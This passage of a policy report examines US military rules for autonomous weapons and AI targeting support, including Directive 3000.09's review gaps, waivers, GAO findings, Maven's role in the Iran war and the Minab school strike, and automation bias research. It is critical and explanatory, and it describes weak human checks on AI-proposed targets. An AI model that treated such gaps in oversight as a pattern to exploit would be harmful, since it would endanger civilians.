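| Bystanders and other non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | Not listed separately |
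| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

Weapons that use AI must also be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles at both stages.

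This list is demanding on paper. Suppose the Army wanted a drone that could find and destroy rocket launchers by itself. Before development, the reviewers would have to verify that its design and intended use accounted for the risk to anything that was not a launcher. That should lead them to ask whether the drone could mistake a truck carrying pipes behind a market for a launcher. The Army might respond by restricting the drone to open desert.

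The timing of the reviews is a weakness, though. Formal development begins at a set milestone for major programs and after an early design review for others. The directive calls for both reviews when the Pentagon develops a weapon and then fields it, so a company that designs a drone with its own money and sells the finished product would seem to need only the later approval. Anduril and many start-ups prefer to work this way. By the time the officials saw such a drone, major design changes would be expensive.

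The directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use through any buying route, so a program cannot avoid review by using the fast track or calling its weapon a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. That exemption is reasonable on a test range, but it is harder to apply when the military sends a new drone to a war zone to see how well it works.

Software updates are another difficult case. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but the directive does not define "substantially." Engineers might retrain an image recognition program every month without changing its code, yet the new version might confuse buses with launchers when the old one did not. Someone would have to notice the new error before anyone could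 judge whether the difference is substantial.

### What "appropriate" human judgment allows

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023).

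Officials' descriptions can make the policy sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." This is true only in the loose sense that somebody decided to launch the weapon.

There are good reasons for flexible wording. A rule that required a person to press a button for every shot would make it impossible to defend a ship against 40 missiles at once. It might also do little good elsewhere, because someone who has to approve 200 targets in a shift may stop looking closely at them.

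But the word "appropriate" gives outsiders almost no standard for judging a weapon. Two officials could disagree about whether a drone allows enough human judgment, and both could cite the directive. The phrase gets a practical meaning only when reviewers apply it to real weapons and reject some, which did not happen for most of the directive's history. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review.

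This may be less alarming than it sounds, because many existing weapons were semi-autonomous or defensive and therefore exempt. Program managers may also have avoided ideas that would need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The procedure was also obscure. One person interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) said it had not been clear whom to talk to or how to start a review. The 2023 revision tried to fix this by adding the working group and a flowchart.

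### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected in realistic conditions, while the 2023 version requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Critics read this as a lower standard, since officials can decide for themselves how much confidence is enough.

The newer phrase is more accurate about what testing can do, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. The critics are right that "sufficient" needs a number, or at least a method for choosing one. The directive assigns the technology chief to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," so its drafters evidently expected someone to set numbers. Publishing those thresholds would address much of the critics' complaint.

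The wording on unintended engagements raises a similar problem. These are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, including attacks that cause more incidental harm than the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to such attacks. The 2023 version keeps that aim, but its glossary defines minimizing as reducing the risk "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives."

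A critic can read this as permission to accept more mistakes when the mission is important. The glossary also explains that the wording was chosen because the only way to reach the lowest possible risk would be never to attack anything, which is true of every weapon. However, the directive does not state what level of risk is acceptable or who must be told what level the reviewers chose.

The revision also dropped the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition described a weapon that could act without further intervention "by a human operator," which became "by an operator" in 2023. The change has little effect, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

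Pentagon officials described the revision as a clarification. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news article, said the core was unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment. Breaking Defense found outside experts who largely agreed. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained paragraphs on AI ethics, but it added no major new limits on what the military could develop.

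The Pentagon's account is mostly convincing, since someone who wanted to weaken the rules would probably not have added a working group that includes lawyers and testers. But whatever its drafters intended, the revision made the written testing standard easier to meet, and officials who want to move faster can now rely on that wording.

### Waivers

The deputy defense secretary can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need," a term the directive does not define. Any official who takes part in the reviews can request the waiver. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require the officials to review the weapon later, so a waiver issued for a brief crisis could still apply years afterwards.

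The waiver removes only the need for senior approval. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but they may be followed less carefully without senior review, which requires someone outside the program to verify that the tests happened and that the lawyers have finished. Without that check, the military service that wants the weapon largely reviews its own work, and the testing office now has fewer people to notice if the service skips steps.

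Congress now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers. Section 1061 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy law, covers "notification of waivers" under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It amends the previous year's provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can ask why a need was urgent and whether it still is. The public may never hear about a waiver, since the Pentagon is only required to tell Congress.

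Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy may have created another way around the directive. Because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than a statute, the strategy's Barrier Removal Board could arguably waive parts of it without any urgent military need. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to report such a waiver to Congress. There is no public sign that the board has tried this, but the possibility helps explain why some members of Congress want to write the directive into law.

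### Software that proposes a target

Most targeting support systems fall outside the directive because they are not weapons, even when they make the decision that matters most.

Suppose the same image recognition program mistakes the six trucks behind the market for rocket launchers in two different operations. In the first, the program is part of an autonomous drone that finds and attacks the trucks. The directive applies to the whole drone, including the program, and three senior officials should have approved the drone twice.

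In the second operation, the program runs on a computer at headquarters. It puts the trucks on a list, a tired planner accepts them, and a crew fires a guided missile at the coordinates. The directive applies to the semi-autonomous missile, which works as the crew intended, but not to the program that made the mistake.

The people in the market die in both cases. The planner in the second operation looked at the target, which is a real difference, but may have added little protection if he or she had twenty seconds and no other evidence.

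The definition of an unintended engagement has the same gap. It covers attacks on things that people did not mean to target. The planner deliberately targeted those trucks because the software had labeled them as launchers, so the strike might not count as an unintended engagement.

The directive also treats software differently depending on whether it is part of the weapon. It lists finding possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If a contractor moves these functions from the drone to a separate program, they can fall outside the directive, though they are just as dangerous.

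*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as part of the weapon. It also calls for closer work with industry, so the proposal is not meant to slow the military down. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change. It argues that people routinely confuse the existing categories and that the pending update is a chance to tighten the definitions and check them against new uses of AI.

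Maven draws on many sources of data, and almost any of them could influence a strike. If a broader definition counted every map layer as part of a weapon, reviewers would spend their time on trivial updates. A workable rule might cover only software that identifies a specific person or object as a target, and require a review only when the military first used it in combat or gave it a new kind of target.

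### The rules Trump rescinded

Until June 2026, NSM-25 partly filled this gap. A framework that accompanied it identified "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, or national security. Software that selects bombing targets would seem to qualify. Before using AI for such a purpose, an agency was supposed to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its users and arrange for human oversight.

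These protections were weaker than they sound, because an agency's own chief AI officer could waive them for a particular system, for instance if they would seriously impede critical operations. No court or outside regulator had to agree. The officer worked for the agency that wanted to use the AI, and much of the work was classified. Toh and Ayoub called the Biden-era rules "inadequate to begin with" and warned in March that Trump might weaken them further. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance less than three months later.

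The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disagrees in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. It says that NSM-25 stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy, while the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting constitutional rights as they speed up their use of AI.

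Trump's memorandum requires testing, holds commanders accountable for lawful use and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It gave the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one. These safeguards could all help with targeting software.

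For targeting software, the most important loss is the link between a dangerous use and a specific set of checks. Under NSM-25, an official who wanted to use AI in a high-impact way had to complete those checks or ask for a waiver. The new memorandum sets broad goals and leaves the details to a governance policy that was due by 3 September. The policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules have their own category of high-impact AI, so a similar link could return. But their drafters were thinking more about benefits and hiring decisions than air strikes.

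### The responsible AI principles

The Pentagon also has general principles for all its AI. Mark Esper, defense secretary in Trump's first term, adopted five of them in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how the AI works and can audit its data and design.
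- **Reliable:** the AI has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in AI, how the Pentagon develops and buys it, the requirements for each system, cooperation with allies and others, and workforce training. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort, such as producing tools and guidance. Of these, 29 were still unfinished by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

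The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of them, told NPR that they are in a memo, not a department instruction, and that the Pentagon has "signaled" that its staff should implement them. The five principles have somewhat more force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Violations would still be hard to prove. For example, a program manager who held two meetings about bias could plausibly claim to have taken deliberate steps.

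Hegseth has kept the label "responsible AI" but changed its emphasis. His January 2026 strategy calls for AI models free of company usage limits that could restrict lawful military uses, and makes the models' objectivity a main criterion for buying them. Neither change contradicts the five principles, but different worries led to those principles, such as whether the software works and whether someone can stop it.

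### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies these ideas. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The ten were the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

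Six of the ten officials who responded said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. This is the finding most likely to mislead, because identifying risks is part of a team's job. It would be more useful to know why the other four teams had found none. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which might be the reason.

Four officials said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes words this more strongly than NPR, reporting that the four said none of their requirements matched the tenets. In either version, the projects did not necessarily violate the tenets, since their requirements may have left them out. Requirements tell developers what to build, so if nobody asks for a way to audit the software, the developers may not include one, and adding it later can be difficult.

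Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, but three did not know. That answer is the most worrying because AI can get worse without anyone changing it. If an enemy paints its launchers a new color, a program that used to detect them may miss them. Directive 3000.09 already requires monitoring for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so an official in charge of one ought to know whether it will be monitored. The published accounts do not link the three answers to particular projects, and some may concern software that is not a weapon.

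The ten organizations did better on governance. All had taken at least one step toward that tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to. Practical problems hindered the rest of the work. A Marine Corps official said that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work takes place. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to an Air Force official, companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Staff need that information to make a model traceable.

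Ten projects cannot show how common any of these problems are, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO asked about fewer than 3 percent of them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The results also depend on what officials chose to report about their own work.

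Four years after the Pentagon issued the tenets, at least three officials working on AI projects in three different organizations could not say whether anyone would monitor the results. The survey was small, but it shows that a problem exists and is not limited to one office.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, several months before Hegseth's AI strategy, so it cannot show how the strategy has affected oversight. It suggests that the Pentagon was struggling to follow its own guidance before Hegseth told it to move faster.

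### Three people and a council without a charter

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the rest of the department apply the principles. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions for this work, including an AI ethicist. GAO found that the division had filled three of them by February 2026, and that officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while it was being reorganized.

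The 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, which have their own responsible AI staff, so the division's three people were not expected to examine all 378 projects. The division supplies expertise and common tools. Officials told GAO that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them, but a division of three has little chance of meeting that demand.

The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other things, including generative AI tools and a government-wide effort on AI risk. During that gap, officials in four organizations ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. For instance, the Air Force was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets its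 duties or how often it must meet, so it could stop meeting again if officials get busy.

Some of this neglect began under Biden, as it did with the civilian harm program. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which includes the division, under Michael, the technology chief. The office had reported directly to the deputy defense secretary. Michael now oversees the staff who promote responsible AI, while also pushing the military to adopt AI quickly and serving as one of the three reviewers before an autonomous weapon enters development. Staff who think a favored project is moving too fast now have to raise the problem with the person responsible for speeding it up, though the arrangement could work well if Michael takes all three jobs seriously.

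GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both in an email. NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report. GAO's earlier recommendations on coordinating AI work and planning the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

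## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System needed no senior review before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, because it is a targeting support system and falls outside Directive 3000.09. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. On the morning of 28 February, at least one American missile also hit a primary school in the town of Minab.

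### From a drone image to a proposed target

Palantir, Google and other companies began building the first Maven software in 2017 because the military was collecting more drone and satellite footage than its analysts could watch. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, says in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) that around 2019 such software could count 20 people in a drone image but not much more.

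The military used Maven in the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Toh and Ayoub write that the military has since used Maven's tools to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Maven now has its own long-term funding. In 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, took over the part of Maven that deals with images and maps.

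Public accounts suggest that a target now passes through roughly these steps:

1. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar and infrared readings, phone locations and social media posts in one place.
2. Image recognition programs mark possible objects of interest, such as vehicles or buildings.
3. A language model combines the results. In Allen's example, it could add that none of the 20 people were there yesterday and that they are standing beside a vehicle with a certain range. It can nearly write the first draft of an intelligence report, which an analyst then reviews.
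4. Officers compare the site with existing target files. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies much of this data, including a code for what each building is. Officers at the command running the war are responsible for checking it, and if it is old, intelligence officers should update it with newer imagery.
5. The software lists the aircraft or artillery within range and recommends one.
6. Lawyers review the strike, a commander approves it, and a crew fires.

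A target that planners chose years ago can enter this process as a finished file, without any new image recognition. If the file has the wrong code for a building, the resulting strike plan may target the wrong place even if everything the software adds later is accurate.

It is unclear how much of this work Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. An officer who asks a model to summarize 50 reports about a site relies on it much less than one who asks it which 50 sites to bomb.

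The most formal evidence concerns a different model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI. Just Security reports that the officer stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. "Contributed" could cover anything from ranking targets to tidying up a report.

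### A thousand targets in a day

A rate of 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but teams working in parallel could have spent longer checking each target. Working around the clock, five teams would have had about seven minutes for each target, 20 teams about 29 minutes, and 100 teams nearly two and a half hours. The Pentagon has not published the actual number of teams.

The pace also fell after the first day. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. At that rate, each of the same 20 teams would have had 84 minutes per strike.

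Many of the targets were not new, either. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. Analysts might, for example, have spent days in 2023 studying a missile bunker that American aircraft struck in the first hour of the war. On this view, the average time per strike greatly understates how carefully the military chose its targets.

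Old target files have to be checked again. A bunker will probably still be a bunker three years later, but an office building may have new tenants. Twenty-nine minutes is plenty of time to compare a recent satellite image with the file, but far too little to find out who uses a building that looks ordinary from above.

Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small," and that mistakes will follow. If the military processes ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the attention. The military may have added reviewers, but by then Central Command had lost nearly all its specialists in preventing civilian harm.

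Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." That speed helps most on the first day of a war, before launchers and commanders have moved. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the number of targets struck with progress toward winning.

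### The school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When staff heard that Tehran was being bombed, they called parents to collect their children. Iranian state media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The first missile hit about an hour later, while many children were still waiting. A teacher who survived said a second followed within a minute.

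Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The strike injured at least 95 other people. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a death toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Early reports gave totals of up to 175. The later counts agree closely, which makes them more credible, although Airwars relied partly on Iranian media and could not visit the site. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though news reports often call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

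The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Workers removed nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. Publicly available Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017, nine years before the strike, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

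The evidence that American forces hit the school is very strong. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate guided munitions and had not gone astray. Video verified by the New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Two sources told CBS News that Israel's military was not operating in the area at the time.

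On 11 March, officials told reporters that a preliminary military investigation had also found the United States responsible. Two of them, cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), said the military was attacking the base and mistook the school for part of it.

The government has still not formally accepted responsibility. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. President Trump first blamed Iran. He later told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report and said, "I don't think it was us."

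### Why it happened, according to unnamed officials

Almost everything publicly known about the cause of the strike comes from anonymous sources. In March they told the New York Times that officers at Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school as a military building. Iran's navy had not been among the agency's top priorities, and investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information.

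In July, a US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The discovery did not reach enough other staffs and agencies, and the people developing targets did not know about it.

That month CNN reported a more damaging explanation from three sources, who said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence because they wanted to move quickly. The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

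In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's AI technology (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). The officials also said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

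These accounts fit together fairly well. A building's use changed and one analyst noticed, but the file stayed the same, and people in a hurry did not check it. Four news organizations reported parts of this story, but they may have shared some sources, so their reports are not necessarily four independent confirmations.

Two of the explanations, that officers relied too much on the software and that they ignored its warnings about old data, also partly conflict. Perhaps both are true, and officers accepted the target because it was on the list but dismissed the warning because nearly every target had one. People who see the same alert hundreds of times a day usually stop reading it. The remedy in that case would be fewer and better warnings, and a rule that nobody can approve a target until someone has dealt with any warnings about it.

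The role of AI is the least certain part. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human one. The September account comes from later in the investigation and from people who took part in it, so it probably deserves more weight. Several basic facts are still unknown:

- whether AI proposed or ranked the school as a target, or Maven only displayed an old file
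- whether the software that gave the warnings was Maven or another program
- whether anyone opened a recent image of the building, and how long they had to do so
- who approved the strike and what they knew about the age of the data

The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian harm program may have contributed too. Wes Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts ended the Civilian Protection Center's work on updating the military's lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. He also said that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date while he still worked there. The problem therefore predated the cuts, which removed some of the people trying to fix it. No official has said publicly whether the school was on a list.

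### What the companies and the Pentagon have answered

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials likewise told O'Connor that AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Both statements could be true of Minab, because a program that accurately displays a wrong label has not malfunctioned. But its designers decide how prominently it shows that a label is ten years old, and whether a planner can click past that notice.

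Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). By then the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Amodei's answer is plausible because the military runs Claude on classified networks. It also means that the company could not have corrected any fault in its model.

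The Pentagon has not published its findings. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the formal investigation would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. By early July, investigators had done much of the work and Central Command was reviewing the results. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right." Lawmakers demanded the report's release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also said Congress had not received enough information.

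In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The report was still unreleased on 26 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

A careful investigation into several intelligence agencies takes time, and parts of the report will have to stay secret. But the Pentagon has moved much faster before. It took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

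### Experiments on trusting the machine

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, and their experiments support Toh and Ayoub's warning by showing that the bias can be strong even when the correct answer is in plain view.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked 80 students to watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight. Half of them had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended what to do. The students knew the gauges were always right and the aid was not always right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

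*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to targeting. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide whether to fire a simulated missile at it. A robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

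That task was hard on purpose, and it makes some sense to accept advice when you barely saw the picture. The volunteers were also not trained officers, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Experience may help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from either a person or an algorithm. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to accept its advice. (Michael Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.)

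Neither the Pentagon nor anyone else appears to have published a similar experiment with Maven and its users, so the size of the effect in a real operations room is unknown. Even a small effect would matter. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors would approve one wrong target, while reviewers who follow bad advice two times in three, as the students with the flight aid did, would approve six or seven.

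Kane and Chaudhry think that language models make this worse because their articulate recommendations and precise coordinates look like the work of a careful analyst. They also cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to how models perform in Maven, where they can work from reports and images that the military supplies. But a fluent summary of an old file could still be very persuasive.

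### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known reports of deference to targeting software in war come from Gaza. According to press reports that Toh and Ayoub cite, Israel's military used a program called Lavender to score people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The signs included being in a chat group with a suspect and frequently changing phones or addresses, though many civilians also do the latter during a war. The military used another system, Gospel, to find suspected militants by comparing phone intercepts, locations, satellite images and other intelligence.

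The most detailed account is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man.

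If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it killed in error. Taking 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male was a weak check. It could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male relative or neighbor who had borrowed the phone.

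The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify each target. Toh and Ayoub acknowledge this response but point to several investigations that found that analysts' checks were uneven. Some analysts reportedly relied on one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and others accepted recommendations with none.

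Both accounts may be accurate, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. The officers' figures remain uncertain because the officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system, but the figures are consistent with laboratory results on how people treat a machine that is usually right.

AI targeting in Gaza is only partly comparable to AI targeting in Iran. Lavender reportedly flagged people based on their habits, while most American targets in Iran were probably military sites, which are easier to recognize. The error at Minab also seems to have started in a file that people wrote rather than in an algorithm's prediction. The two cases are similar mainly in the last step, when someone with many targets and little time had to decide whether to check further.

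### Whether better software would have saved the school

The military was making this kind of mistake long before it had AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, gave the military a target in Belgrade that the CIA believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the staff was overworked.

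A fairly simple program could compare each target's file with the latest satellite image and put the target on hold if a fence, a playground or a new entrance had appeared. Unlike an analyst, it could do this for thousands of sites every night. It would have had about ten years to detect the school in Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software did flag the old intelligence, and the failure was by people rather than the software.

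This is a good argument for building such tools, but it does not show that the current ones have reduced civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian protection features in AI tools, "so they don't get them." In Lewis's experience, mistaken strikes often start with a false assumption that nobody questions, and AI that copies the existing process only makes the same error faster. Lewis wants features like the layer of civilian information that the Civilian Protection Center developed for Maven. Palantir has also begun to stress civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

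The evidence from earlier wars is discouraging but weak. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the military's first uses of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that AI had reduced it. However, Trump loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, and the military then carried out many more of them, so civilian deaths might have risen as much or even more without Maven. To separate the effects, the military would have to record which strikes used AI and what happened to the people nearby. Lewis makes the same point about Iran, arguing that without assessments after strikes, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

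### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, two days before Bloomberg published its investigation of Minab, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted strikes. They argued that people have less time to step in as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the concern applied to software like Maven, where a person still makes the decision, as well as to autonomous weapons.

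Much of the earlier debate in Washington was about whether a person would make that decision. Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. Senator Gillibrand complained to Hegseth that she had not heard him promise the same about final targeting decisions. Such a promise would be worth having, but it probably would not have helped in Minab, because nobody has suggested that a machine ordered that strike, and people were in charge during all the reported failures.

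Just Security asks the more useful questions, about how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs for the check to work. Someone who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell that it rests on an old label. The answer also depends on the target, since checking a building in a town may take more than an hour, while a missile launcher in open desert may take only a minute to confirm.

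The Pentagon could measure how well reviewers check targets without waiting for a law. Maven could log how long each reviewer spent on a target, whether they opened a recent image and how often they rejected a target. If reviewers approved nearly all of 1,000 targets in a day, either the list was very accurate or the checking was very poor. To tell which, the military could add a few known schools and clinics to the list during an exercise and count how many of them reviewers approve.

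## What contracts with AI companies disclose, hide and forbid

The Pentagon's contracts with Palantir partly determine whether it can log how long officers spend on each target in Maven, or find out why the software ranked one building above another. For this reason, Toh and Ayoub treat purchasing as a safety matter. A buyer may not know which conditions to test if it doesn't know how a company trained its software, and may miss a security flaw if it can't inspect the software.

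A buyer can learn a lot about a program without seeing its code. Testers could, for example, show it 300 pictures of trucks and count its mistakes. But only the company can tell them how it trained the program.

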